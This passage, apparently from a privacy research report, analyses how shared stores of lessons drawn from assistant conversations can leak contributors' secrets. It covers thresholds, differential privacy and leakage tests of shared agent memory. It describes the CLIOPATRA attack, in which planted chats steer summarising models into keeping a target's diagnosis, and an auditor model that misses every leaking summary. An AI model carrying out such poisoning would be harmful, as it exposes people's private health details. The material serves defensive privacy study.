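Membership in a group can also reveal a secret that all its members share. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues showed in *ℓ-diversity* that a k-anonymous table can reveal a sensitive value when the values within a group vary little. If five rows might be the dentist's and all five list cancer, a reader can learn the dentist's diagnosis without knowing which row is the dentist's. *ℓ-diversity* proposes requiring a mix of sensitive values in every group.

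That remedy doesn't suit lessons, because a lesson about tax debts comes only from people who had them. Suppose an association runs an assistant for its ten member practices and sets k, the number of users required behind each lesson, at 8. If a lesson appears about what to do after falling behind on tax, anyone who knows the rule can tell that at least eight of the ten owners fell behind. The chance that an owner picked at random fell behind is at least k/N, where N is the number of people who could have contributed, so here it is at least 80 per cent. Lowering k to 5 would reduce this minimum to 50 per cent. With a million possible contributors, either threshold would reveal almost nothing.

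#### One person, several accounts

Someone with a work account and a private account unintentionally counts as two contributors. An attacker can deliberately create enough accounts to supply all but one of the k contributors required for a lesson. *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* describes an early version of this attack on recommendation systems, in which fake accounts built around a person's known interests revealed other things the person liked.

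Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own copy of Clio. The attacker starts with a few facts about the target and adds enough similar chats for the cluster containing the target's chat to reach the minimum size. The added chats contain text designed to make the models keep the target's private detail. The attacker then reads the published summary.

The targets were 100 invented medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real chats on other subjects. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the user in each target chat. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 per cent of targets, compared with 22 per cent for a model that guessed from the same facts without seeing any summaries. A more cautious attacker, which answered only when a summary seemed to give the disease, answered for 17 per cent of targets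 and was always right.

More traffic made the attack harder. When the cautious attacker knew five symptoms, it could answer for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 chats but only 2 per cent among 100,000. Those few answers were still all correct.

Across four families of models, the privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places and that age and gender were common demographic information.

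Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what it would gain. The attacker would have to plant chats without knowing a study's question or dates, and those chats would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for Clio but would be much weaker for a shared store, which may accept contributions every day and lets any user check whether an attempt has worked. An operator could make the attack harder, though not impossible, by counting only paid or long-standing accounts.

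#### Before and after one person joins

A reader can also compare the store at two times. Suppose a store serves a few dozen practices, k is 10, and nine owners have asked about working through chemotherapy. On Sunday, a search for the subject finds nothing. The dentist starts using the assistant on Monday, and a lesson appears on Tuesday. A colleague who knows when the dentist joined can guess that the dentist was the tenth contributor.

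A change to an existing lesson can be just as revealing. If "tell staff in person" becomes "tell staff in person, but speak first to anyone who has lost a relative to the same disease", the addition probably came from only the latest user to support the lesson, even though the lesson had more than k supporters throughout.

*You Might Also Like*, by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, showed that changes in a system's recommendations over time could reveal a single user's purchases. Published counts can also reveal information about a single user. In an example from Anthropic, a cluster of 100 conversations is reported as 70 per cent low frustration and 29 per cent medium, so the remaining conversation must be high frustration.

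Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, so comparing studies reveals little about any one user. A shared store of lessons can't resample this way because it keeps building on the same contributors. The operator can hide the counts and update lessons in batches, each with at least k new contributors, although an attacker with enough accounts could fill most of a batch. Deletions need the same care, since a lesson that disappears when one person leaves reveals that they contributed to it. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to the count.

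### Similar questions, different cases

All of this assumes that the grouped conversations are alike. Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 of Clio's assignments by hand and found that, on average, about 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. That is accurate enough for a chart of popular topics. But if k is 10 and a group has exactly ten contributors, a 3 per cent error rate gives about a one in four chance that at least one doesn't belong, assuming independent errors.

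Cases on the same topic can also differ in the detail that matters. Nine owners may have needed an operation with a known recovery time, while the dentist's chemotherapy had no definite end. A model could easily group all ten under "announcing shorter hours for medical treatment" and conclude that staff cope well when they get a return date. That would be bad advice for anyone in the dentist's position, but it would look well supported because it was drawn from ten cases.

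The threshold itself can lead to such mergers. Anthropic combines clusters that are too small to meet its minimums, so some published clusters cover distinct activities. Small differences in how the model words its summaries can also split one topic across several clusters, and a lesson with enough supporters might never reach k. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so a lesson could appear or vanish even if its supporters stay the same.

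### The lessons a threshold removes

Requiring several users behind each lesson first excludes lessons about rare problems. For a store with 100,000 contributors, the Poisson model from the earlier calculation of matching people can be used to estimate how often a lesson would qualify.

| How common the problem is | Expected contributors | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 1,000 | 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |
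| 1 person in 5,000 | 20 | Almost certain | Over 99% | Almost never |
| 1 person in 20,000 | 5 | 88% | 3% | Almost never |

Requiring several users behind each lesson can exclude lessons about the rarest problems. Someone with one of these problems probably knows nobody else who has had it, and there may be little written about it for a model to learn from, so another user's experience could help them more than it would help someone with a common problem. Tamkin and colleagues accept the same loss in Clio, which they say isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

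The ShareMem experiments suggest that the loss could be large. Each website's lessons came from a single simulated user, so even a k of 2 would have excluded every lesson specific to one website. General lessons about browsing might have qualified, but nobody has measured how much of the gain from sharing comes from them.

### Choosing k

A high k makes most of the attacks harder. If k is 50, a practice with six employees can't fill a group by itself, and an attacker needs 49 accounts instead of the nine needed when k is 10. One unusual case also has less influence on the lesson's wording. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI publishes figures on ChatGPT use only when they combine data from at least 100 users.

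But those figures describe usage, and a threshold of 100 would leave a store of lessons with mostly common advice, which a language model could often give anyway. A high k also increases the pressure to merge unlike cases, and in a small, known population it reveals more about each member. A high k adds little protection to a lesson like "tell staff before treatment starts", which wouldn't identify anyone even if only one person had contributed to it.

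The case for a low k is therefore strongest when the text is general and the subject harmless, such as a workaround for a software bug. For health, money or family matters, requiring more contributors is probably worth losing some lessons. Anthropic reasons similarly that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters much less if they like swimming than if they asked how to end a relationship. An operator could require, for example, five contributors for advice on changing the opening hours on a website and 50, from different practices, for advice on working through chemotherapy.

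## What differential privacy can guarantee for shared lessons

With a fixed threshold, the appearance of a lesson can reveal the last person who contributed to it. Differential privacy avoids this by making the result partly random and limiting how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The operator chooses the limit and can prove that the software stays within it. The proof doesn't depend on a language model following a prompt, whereas the protection in Clio and most rewriting tools does.

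### What ε and δ mean

Let D be a collection of conversations, and D′ the same collection with one record added or removed. M is the process that turns a collection into published lessons, and it must include some randomness. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr stands for probability. S can be any set of outputs an observer might look for, such as every version of the store that mentions chemotherapy. D and D′ can swap places, so one record can't make an output much less likely either.

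ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and a smaller value gives more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance on top, which covers rare outputs that break the ratio. When δ is zero, e^ε is also the most by which the published lessons can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular record is in the collection. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8.

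| Attacker's belief beforehand | Highest possible belief at ε = 1 | Highest possible belief at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attack may gain much less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee alone rules out very little, so an operator who relies on it needs other evidence that the store is safe.

A δ of one in a million is too large for a collection of a million conversations, because a process that picked one conversation at random and published it in full would still satisfy the definition, with ε = 0. The operator should therefore keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

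The limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if the attacker is the receptionist who attended the staff meeting or someone who has filled the store with fake accounts. But it applies only to what the process publishes, so the operator and its staff can still read the original conversations.

### One conversation, one user or one fact

The guarantee protects whatever the operator counts as one record. If a record is a single conversation, a person with many conversations gets less protection. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the general conversion. When a fact affects k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

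Suppose the dentist mentions the cancer in eight chats, and the operator protects each chat with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. Across all eight chats, the guarantee for the cancer is only ε = 8, and δ rises to about 0.17 per cent. To protect each user rather than each chat, the operator can limit each person's total influence, for example by drawing on only one conversation per account. Lin and colleagues note that a process designed around the larger unit can give a better guarantee than converting one from the smaller unit.

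Protecting each user still doesn't fully protect a fact that several users mention. If three employees also ask the assistant how to manage during the dentist's chemotherapy, the diagnosis appears in four accounts.

| What the operator protects (ε = 1, δ = one in a million) | Where the diagnosis appears | Guarantee for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Eight of the dentist's chats | ε = 8, δ = 0.17% |
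| One user | Eight of the dentist's chats | ε = 1, δ = 0.0001% |
| One user | The accounts of the dentist and three employees | ε = 4, δ = 0.003% |

At ε = 4, a belief can rise from 50 to 98 per cent. The dentist can't prevent this by opting out, and may not know that the employees asked. Pufferfish, a framework that Lin and colleagues also describe, protects a secret directly by comparing the outputs expected if the secret were true with those expected if it were false. But the operator must specify how the secret could appear in different people's conversations, and few operators could say who talks about whom.

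People who appear in only one contributor's conversations are better protected than people who appear in several. If a dentist is the only contributor who mentions a hygienist, removing the dentist's data also removes the hygienist's story, so a guarantee for the dentist covers the hygienist too, even if nobody listed her as someone to protect.

### Why a true anecdote can't get through

Suppose the dentist's anecdote could never appear in the store without the dentist's data. Let S be every version of the store that contains the anecdote, and D′ the collection without the dentist. Since Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is zero, the definition gives:

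Pr[the anecdote appears] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

If δ is one in a million, the anecdote has at most that chance of appearing. Raising ε doesn't raise this limit, because ε only scales the chance that the anecdote would appear without the user's data, which is zero. A better model or algorithm can't raise it either, because the limit follows from the definition of differential privacy.

The limit doesn't affect advice such as "tell staff before treatment starts", which a model might well write without the dentist's data. The process could also produce a vivid story that it might have made up anyway, but then the story's appearance is no evidence that the events happened. An operator who wants to share true anecdotes has to publish them outside the guarantee, perhaps with the contributor's explicit consent, though the hygienist would still not have agreed.

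#### How many supporters a lesson needs

The same argument extends to a lesson that several people support. Let p_k be the chance that the lesson appears when k users support it, with p_0 = 0. Adding one supporter can raise the chance to at most e^ε times its previous value, plus δ. Repeating this step k times gives:

p_k ≤ δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This is the same sum as in the conversion for k records. When the sum nears 100 per cent, it is no longer a useful limit, and a second limit becomes the tighter one. The definition also applies to the chance that the lesson stays out, so each new supporter can shrink that chance by at most a factor of about e^ε. The table combines both limits for δ = one in a million.

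| Supporters | Highest possible chance at ε = 1 | Highest possible chance at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 1.3% | Almost certain |
| 14 | 70% | Almost certain |
| 18 | Over 99% | Almost certain |

At ε = 1, a lesson with ten supporters is almost never shared, though it would pass a plain threshold of ten. With fourteen supporters, it has a better than even chance of being shared.

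Computer scientists have studied this problem as private partition selection, or choosing which items from an open-ended list to publish. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* also starts from a zero chance of publishing an item that no user holds, because that item isn't in the data. *Differentially private partition selection* (2022) proves an upper limit on the chance of publishing an item held by k users, and gives an algorithm that reaches that limit when each user holds only one item. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) confirms that result and improves on it for users with several items.

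A simple method, described by Desfontaines (2020), comes close to the limit. The software counts the distinct users behind each item, adds random noise to each count and publishes the items whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. Google's Urania, a system for summarising how people use chatbots, includes a version of this method. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the threshold, which comes to 14 at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. With that threshold, an item with ten users behind it would appear about 0.5 per cent of the time, one with 14 users 27 per cent and one with 15 users 73 per cent. All of these rates are below the theoretical maximum.

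The threshold for publishing a lesson rises steeply when people can contribute to more than one. If each user can support up to ten lessons, Urania's formula divides ε and δ by ten for each lesson, which raises the threshold from 14 to 132. Newer methods use the privacy guarantee more efficiently, but an operator would still have to choose between letting each person contribute to many lessons and publishing lessons about less common problems.

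These methods also assume that different users hold exactly the same item, such as a word or a search query. But people describe a staff meeting in different words, so a shared store first needs a way to combine many conversations into one text without relying too much on any one of them.

### Writing synthetic examples one token at a time

Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, have a language model write new examples that resemble a private collection. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving each possible next token a probability. Tang and colleagues add the privacy protection at that point:

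1. The software draws records at random from the collection and divides them into groups that don't overlap.
2. For each group, the model reads that group's records and the text written so far, and produces probabilities for the next token.
3. The software averages the groups' probabilities, adds random noise and picks the token with the highest result.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again with a new random draw, until the example is complete or reaches a maximum length.

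Suppose the text so far is "The owner told the", and only one of ten groups includes the dentist's chat. The model might strongly favour "hygienist" when using that group and "staff" when using the other nine. One group can add at most a tenth to the average for any token, so "hygienist" is unlikely to be chosen even after noise is added. To keep the noise from producing nonsense, the software can also consider only tokens that the model rates as likely without seeing any private records.

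Each token adds some privacy loss, and the total over the whole text determines ε. Drawing records at random for each token keeps the total down, because most records aren't used for any given token.

Tang and colleagues tested the examples by giving four of them to a small version of GPT-3 and measuring its accuracy on five tasks.

| Task | No examples | Examples written from instructions alone | Private examples, ε = 1 | Private examples, ε = 8 | No privacy protection |
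|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news stories | 47.9% | 68.0% | 64.1% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Sort encyclopaedia entries | 30.4% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 82.3% |
| Sort questions by type | 35.4% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Find a film's genre | 17.2% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Find a film's director | 47.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% | 80.1% |

At ε = 1, privacy reduced accuracy only slightly in the first three tasks and more in the last two. Results at that setting varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Tang and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records, a level that would allow publishing a random record. They report that a stricter δ is feasible. With the news stories, making δ ten times smaller raised ε from 1 to 1.9.

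The column for examples written from instructions alone gives a harder baseline for a shared store to beat. The model wrote these examples without access to private records, and they worked about as well for news stories as the private ones did. At ε = 1, the private records clearly helped only with the encyclopaedia entries. At ε = 8, they also clearly helped with finding a film's genre. Current models contain far more knowledge than that version of GPT-3, so for common problems a store of private lessons may add even less to what the model could write on its own. Contributors' experience is more likely to help where the model has little knowledge, but those are often rare problems with too few supporters for a lesson to be detected above the noise.

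Sorting news is also much easier than advising someone about an illness. A synthetic lesson written this way would describe a composite case. If most contributors had told their staff early and it had gone well, the text would probably reflect that, but the person in it would be fictional. A recipient's assistant should therefore present the lesson as an illustration, not as something that happened to another user.

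The model that writes the examples reads the original records, so the operator has to trust it. Tang and colleagues suggest running a trusted open model once, offline, and giving only the finished examples to the model that serves users.

### Voting on an answer

Another approach leaves the records unchanged and protects each answer. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) builds on a 2024 method in which the software divides the private examples into non-overlapping groups and asks the model the same question once with each group. When the answer must come from a fixed set, each group's answer counts as one vote, and the software adds noise to the totals and picks the answer with the highest noisy total.

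Suppose a dentist asks whether to tell staff in person or by email. Seven groups favour in person and three favour email. Changing one contributor's record can change at most one group's vote, which could make it six to four. The noise has to be large enough to hide that difference, and with only ten votes it can easily change the winner. Koskela and colleagues calculate that at ε = 0.5, the noise in their test was about as large as the total number of votes. They note that more groups would help but would also require more calls to the model for every question.

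Longer answers rarely match, so voting on whole texts doesn't work. The 2024 method instead counts the keywords in the groups' answers, adds noise to the counts, and has a model write a new answer from the most common keywords. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) groups answers by meaning. The model answers once for each of 100 groups of private examples and 100 groups of public ones. A differentially private process then finds the centres of the main clusters, and the software takes the public answer closest to each centre. A model chooses among these candidates, so no wording from an answer based on private examples reaches the user.

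They tested this on patients' questions to doctors, with another model scoring the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Score at ε = 1 | Score at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, private examples only | 2.52 | 2.68 |
| Keywords, private and public examples | 2.58 | 2.71 |
| Joo and colleagues' method, private and public examples | 2.82 | 3.11 |

Public examples from a different medical website, with no private data, scored 2.75. So the keyword method gave worse answers than ignoring the private records, even at ε = 8. Joo and colleagues' method did better, and at ε = 1 it almost matched the 2.86 scored with four unprotected private examples. But it also used public examples from the same website as the private ones, which the 2.75 baseline did not. Some of the improvement may come from better public data rather than the patients' records.

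### What reuse and updating cost

Synthetic examples have an important advantage over voting because of a property called post-processing. Anything computed from a differentially private output has the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the private data. Once the operator has generated a synthetic lesson at ε = 1, any number of recipients can retrieve it, and their assistants can rephrase it or combine it with other text, without weakening that guarantee.

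Voting uses the private records again for each question, so the privacy loss adds up. Under basic composition, two outputs with ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂, and their δ values also add. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, then 80 answers from the same records bring the total to 8. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with use. An operator therefore sets a privacy budget, the highest total it will allow. Lahjouji and Colaco say that tracking this budget across an agent's whole session is an open problem, because a single task can involve many queries.

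#### Retrieving the closest cases

The budget is a particular problem for stores that search for similar cases. Earlier voting methods picked examples at random, which uses less of the budget but often produces examples unrelated to the question. Koskela and colleagues instead retrieve the records most similar to the question and divide them into groups. They give each record its own budget. Each use of a record draws on that budget, and the system stops using the record before it would exceed the budget.

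On two classification tasks, retrieving similar examples gave more accurate answers than picking examples at random. Retrieval also helped in many cases on questions about documents, especially at high values of ε. In the classification tests, the settings allowed each record to be used only once. A real store with these settings would lose its most useful records first. For example, the dentist's conversation might help the first person who asks about chemotherapy and staff, but it couldn't be used for anyone who asks later.

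The proof also requires that changing one record changes the retrieved set by at most one record. A search that compares the question with every record meets this condition. A very large store would probably need faster, approximate search, which Koskela and colleagues leave to future work.

#### Adding new conversations

A shared store keeps receiving conversations, and each update can use more of the privacy budget. If the operator rereads the whole collection every month and publishes new lessons at ε = 1, the total reaches 12 after a year. If the operator reads only the new conversations each month, a person who appears in just one month's batch keeps the guarantee of ε = 1, although someone who contributes every month still reaches 12.

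However, small batches make it harder for lessons to qualify. Suppose 24 people a year ask about the same problem, two each month. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, their lesson could be almost certain to appear in a single yearly batch, but would have at most a 0.0004 per cent chance of appearing in each monthly batch. The operator has to choose between waiting longer for lessons, accepting a weaker guarantee and losing lessons about less common problems.

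Separate batches may not keep privacy losses separate. Lin and colleagues report that when δ is above zero, the simple rule for separate batches can fail if new data depend on earlier outputs. Such dependence is likely in a shared store, because people who follow the advice they get will later tell their assistants how it went.

Differential privacy makes deletion easier to handle than a plain threshold does. If the dentist leaves, a synthetic lesson can stay in the store without revealing much about them, since it would have been almost as likely to appear without their data. Rewriting the lesson from the remaining conversations would use more of the other contributors' privacy budgets, though the operator may still have a legal duty to do so.

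### Urania's summaries

Urania is the closest thing to a differentially private version of Clio. It publishes summaries of what people use a chatbot for, and it works in four stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and software converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A differentially private algorithm finds the centres of the main clusters, and the software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
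3. The software adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that look too small. For the rest, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A model writes a summary of each cluster from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

The last model receives only the keywords, so it can't repeat the dentist's story even if someone manipulates it. Planted chats like those Annamalai and colleagues used against their copy of Clio could still change a summary, but they couldn't weaken the guarantee for a target's conversation. The keyword list must come from public data or a differentially private process, because a rare word on the list could reveal that somebody used it.

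#### How much the summaries lose

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, which has no formal privacy guarantee, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the simplified version's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each ε in the table is the sum of the ε values for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

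| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the private clustering algorithm, which found fewer usable centres as the noise increased, and they suggest that a better algorithm might reduce the loss. They couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but small ones seem the most likely.

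When a language model compared pairs of summaries, it rated Urania's above the simplified Clio's in 62 to 70 per cent of cases. But both systems scored poorly when the model rated the summaries separately, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that people would penalize this loss of detail more than the model did.

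The Urania paper also reports a small privacy test with 100 invented conversations. In some runs, one of the conversations was about a sensitive medical matter, and an attacker tried to tell from the summaries whether it was present. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 200 runs, a difference that small could easily be chance. Urania's ε in this test was 21, which would allow an attacker's odds to rise more than a billionfold, so the guarantee itself provided almost no protection.

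#### A stricter guarantee at Google's scale

Google has since used Urania with a far stricter guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini, Google's assistant. Its published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero. At that level, an attacker's belief can rise from 50 per cent to at most 51 per cent.

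This is possible because the study is large. Its roughly 800 clusters contain about 2,500 conversations each on average, and noise that hides one conversation barely changes the totals for a group that size. A store with a few thousand contributors couldn't offer the same guarantee and still provide much information.

The guarantee also applies to individual conversations rather than to everything a user contributes. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, the conversion gives ε = 2, which allows a belief held with 50 per cent confidence to rise to 88 per cent. A shared store would need user-level protection and a way to update the summaries as new conversations arrive, both of which Liu and colleagues list as open problems.

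Urania's cluster titles, such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing", describe what people asked for but not what worked. A model writing a lesson from keywords like "staff", "illness" and "meeting" would draw most of the advice from its general knowledge. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues also had a model answer yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and published the percentages with noise added. An operator could use the same technique to check advice against users' experience, for example by having a model record whether each user who told staff in advance said it went well. With 200 such users and ε = 1, the noise would typically shift the result by less than one percentage point.

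A recipient would then get a general rule and a real success rate, but not anyone's story. The operator would have to write the questions without looking at individual cases, since a question about inherited dental practices would identify the dentist before anyone answered it. The success rate would also depend on who reports back, and people whose staff took the news badly may be less likely to do so.

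### Lessons in agent memory

Researchers have not yet combined these methods with a shared store of lessons. In an October 2026 survey of learning between organisations' agents, Yang and colleagues write that differentially private text generation would add a formal guarantee but that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied it to agents' memory. The systems they found that exchange text or rules keep the original records local and have no formal privacy mechanism, though two of them test their shared text by trying to reconstruct the private data from it.

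No later work appears to have filled the gap. Lin and colleagues survey research up to 10 November 2026, and the skill-sharing systems they describe rely on filters to remove private content. They also discuss a system with a formal guarantee for an agent's memory, but it protects one user's memory from outsiders who see the agent's answers.

In that system, *DP-MemView* (2026), the original memory stays inside a trusted component. When the agent needs something from it, the component chooses at random among texts written in advance, favoring the more useful ones. Each choice uses some of the privacy budget for the private attributes involved, such as the user's health. When that budget runs out, the agent gets a generic text instead. Someone who sees all the agent's answers can therefore learn only a limited amount about the user's health, however many questions they ask.

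The same design could limit what a recipient learns about a contributor only if the operator can write useful texts in advance without using private conversations. For a booking assistant, a text such as "prefers morning appointments" may be enough. But a store of lessons is meant to pass on experience that nobody has written down yet, so its texts are harder to write in advance.

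## Leakage measured in systems that share memory between users

The systems that already pass lessons between users have no formal guarantee, so the only way to learn how well they protect contributors is to test them. Many of the tests use planted facts, or canaries, which are invented private details that researchers put into test data. If one turns up in the wrong place, something must have leaked.

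### Keeping private text out of shared lessons

*Who Remembers What?* describes MIXUA, a memory system from researchers at Amazon Web Services and the University of Southern California, and CrossLearnBench, their benchmark for testing it. In the main experiment, five invented users each worked with seven agents. Each agent was a model together with the software that runs it, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

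MIXUA sorts what it learns into four scopes, which determine who can read an entry.

| Scope | Who can read an entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | One user with one agent | This user wants short replies from this agent |
| User | One user with any agent | The user's preferred document format |
| Agent | Every user of one agent | A mistake this agent tends to make with a tool |
| Global | Everyone | A defect in a software library |

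After each task, a model splits the session record into two streams. The reusable stream holds the technical lesson, with identifying details made general. For example, a file path containing someone's name becomes a placeholder. The protected stream holds facts about the user rather than the task, such as an employer or a preferred date format. Neither stream may contain identity numbers or passwords. A separate writer then turns each stream into entries, without access to the other stream. The software labels each entry with its source stream, and a protected entry can go only into its owner's user or pair scope.

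A writer therefore can't expose a protected entry to other users by misjudging it, whereas ShareMem relies on a prompt to prevent this. But MIXUA's rule works only if the split is right. If the model put the dentist's chemotherapy in the reusable stream because it is relevant to the advice, the rule would not protect it.

MIXUA can also have a model review its store after each round of tasks. The model rereads all the entries, widens or narrows their scopes and merges duplicates, but it is not allowed to widen a protected entry's scope beyond its owner.

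#### The planted files

The tasks came from seven existing benchmarks, mostly for programming and spreadsheets. The researchers gave each user nine identifying details, including a name, a home address and a social security number, and 14 other facts, such as a medical condition or a list of recent web searches. They decided which of the 14 were private by matching each user with a real respondent to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey. One user regarded one of the 14 as private, and another regarded 12 that way.

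Before each attempt, software put the nine details and three of the other facts into files with ordinary names in the agent's working folder. One file was always a half-completed form, such as a loan application. The agent didn't need these files for its task but could come across them while looking around.

The researchers tested a one-step writer, which returns all its edits in a single response, and a multi-step writer, which can inspect the store and make several edits. They tested each with and without the review.

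| Version of MIXUA | Gain in tasks passed (points) | Attempts that opened a planted file | Private facts in a forbidden scope | Preference leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step writer | 15.3 | 26% | 0 | 4.8% |
| One-step writer with review | 16.3 | 24% | 0 | 3.6% |
| Multi-step writer | 12.8 | 11% | 4 | 1.3% |
| Multi-step writer with review | 14.0 | 12% | 0 | 0.9% |

The gains are relative to agents with no memory and cover the second and third of three rounds. A single memory that everyone could read gained 11.5 points. MIXUA also gained 10.7 to 13.9 points on tasks that only a different user with a different agent had tried before, so much of the benefit came from other people's experience.

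In one case, an agent working on a programming puzzle read a planted passport renewal worksheet, and its record of the session included the holder's name, age, date of birth and address. The splitter passed on the puzzle's solution and a protected note that mentioned the worksheet but none of its contents. Two lessons from that session later reached other users, and neither contained any of the planted details.

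#### How the probes looked for leaks

A probe checks whether one planted fact appears in one place where it shouldn't. The researchers ran about 18,000 probes on each version, so the four violations amount to about 0.02 per cent. That rate is low partly because most of the probes had little chance of finding a leak. In the version that leaked, agents opened a planted file in only 11 per cent of attempts, and a fact that the agent never read can't get into a lesson. If every attempt had the same number of probes, only about 2,000 of them involved an attempt in which the agent opened a planted file, and the four violations are 0.2 per cent of those.

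Leakage wasn't zero in every test, either. When the researchers assigned tasks at random, the one-step writer with review let through two private facts in 9,753 probes with five users, three in 57,913 probes with 20 users, and none in 268,215 probes with 100 users.

Every probe searched for the exact text of the planted fact. A judging model also checked for paraphrases, but only in a 20 per cent sample. If a birth date had become "in his early forties", the text search would have missed it, and the judge would have had a one in five chance of checking it. Cost may have been a reason for sampling. The judge accounted for about $23,100 of the $70,300 the four main studies cost, so checking everything would probably have added more than $90,000.

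Neither check tested whether someone could identify the person behind a lesson. The judge received one fact at a time and assessed whether the text revealed it. A lesson that mentioned a small town, a trade and an inherited business could pass every probe, yet a neighbour might still recognise the contributor from the combination. The results therefore show how often known facts leaked, but nobody has measured how often contributors could be reidentified from the same lessons.

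The planted files were also easy to leave out of a lesson. A loan application has nothing to do with a programming bug, so a writer has no reason to mention it. The dentist's illness is harder to leave out because it is part of the problem the lesson is meant to solve.

The preference leaks may be a better guide to details like that, because preferences do affect how an agent should do the task. Each user wanted a summary document with a particular file name, date format and order of sections, and stated this only in the first round. In 0.9 to 4.8 per cent of probes, one user's preference appeared in another user's memory. Even the lowest rate is about 40 times the highest rate for private facts in the main experiment. A leaked file name is harmless, but a writer that treats one person's preference as part of the task could do the same with one person's circumstances.

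The scopes did help with preferences. When the researchers stored the same protected material with only a global scope, 5.5 per cent of probes found a leak, compared with 26.3 per cent with only an agent scope. The researchers still warn that low leakage in their probes doesn't justify deploying shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

### Sharing edits instead of conversations

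MIXUA's splitter receives the full session, so users have to trust whoever runs it. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the session with the user. Each user's agent has its own library of skill files. After a task, the agent writes a patch of proposed additions, edits and deletions to those files and sends only the patch to a server. An agent on the server compares everyone's patches and sends each user a tailored update. The prompt for writing patches prohibits task-specific values, identifiers and one-off results.

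To audit the system, a model listed the details in the original session records and marked 1,123 of them as sensitive. A detail counted as leaked if the audited text contained it word for word, or if two models from different companies both flagged the text as revealing it.

| Text | Share of sensitive details revealed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of the session | 52.0% |
| Public description of the task | 22.5% |
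| Patch sent to the server | 5.1% |
| Skill library after the last round | 3.1% |
| Update sent back to users | 0.1% |
| Patch from an unrelated type of task | 0.1% |

The drop from 52 to 5 per cent is some of the best evidence that an instruction to generalise protects people, because an ordinary summary also shortens the session but reveals ten times as much.

The figure for the library is about 35 times the figure for the update. Yang, Yao and colleagues emphasise the update figure, but an agent works from the library, where small leaks can build up over many rounds. Some of the library's 3.1 per cent may be harmless, because each user has a separate library that can contain that user's own details. An operator would need to measure what one user's library reveals about other users.

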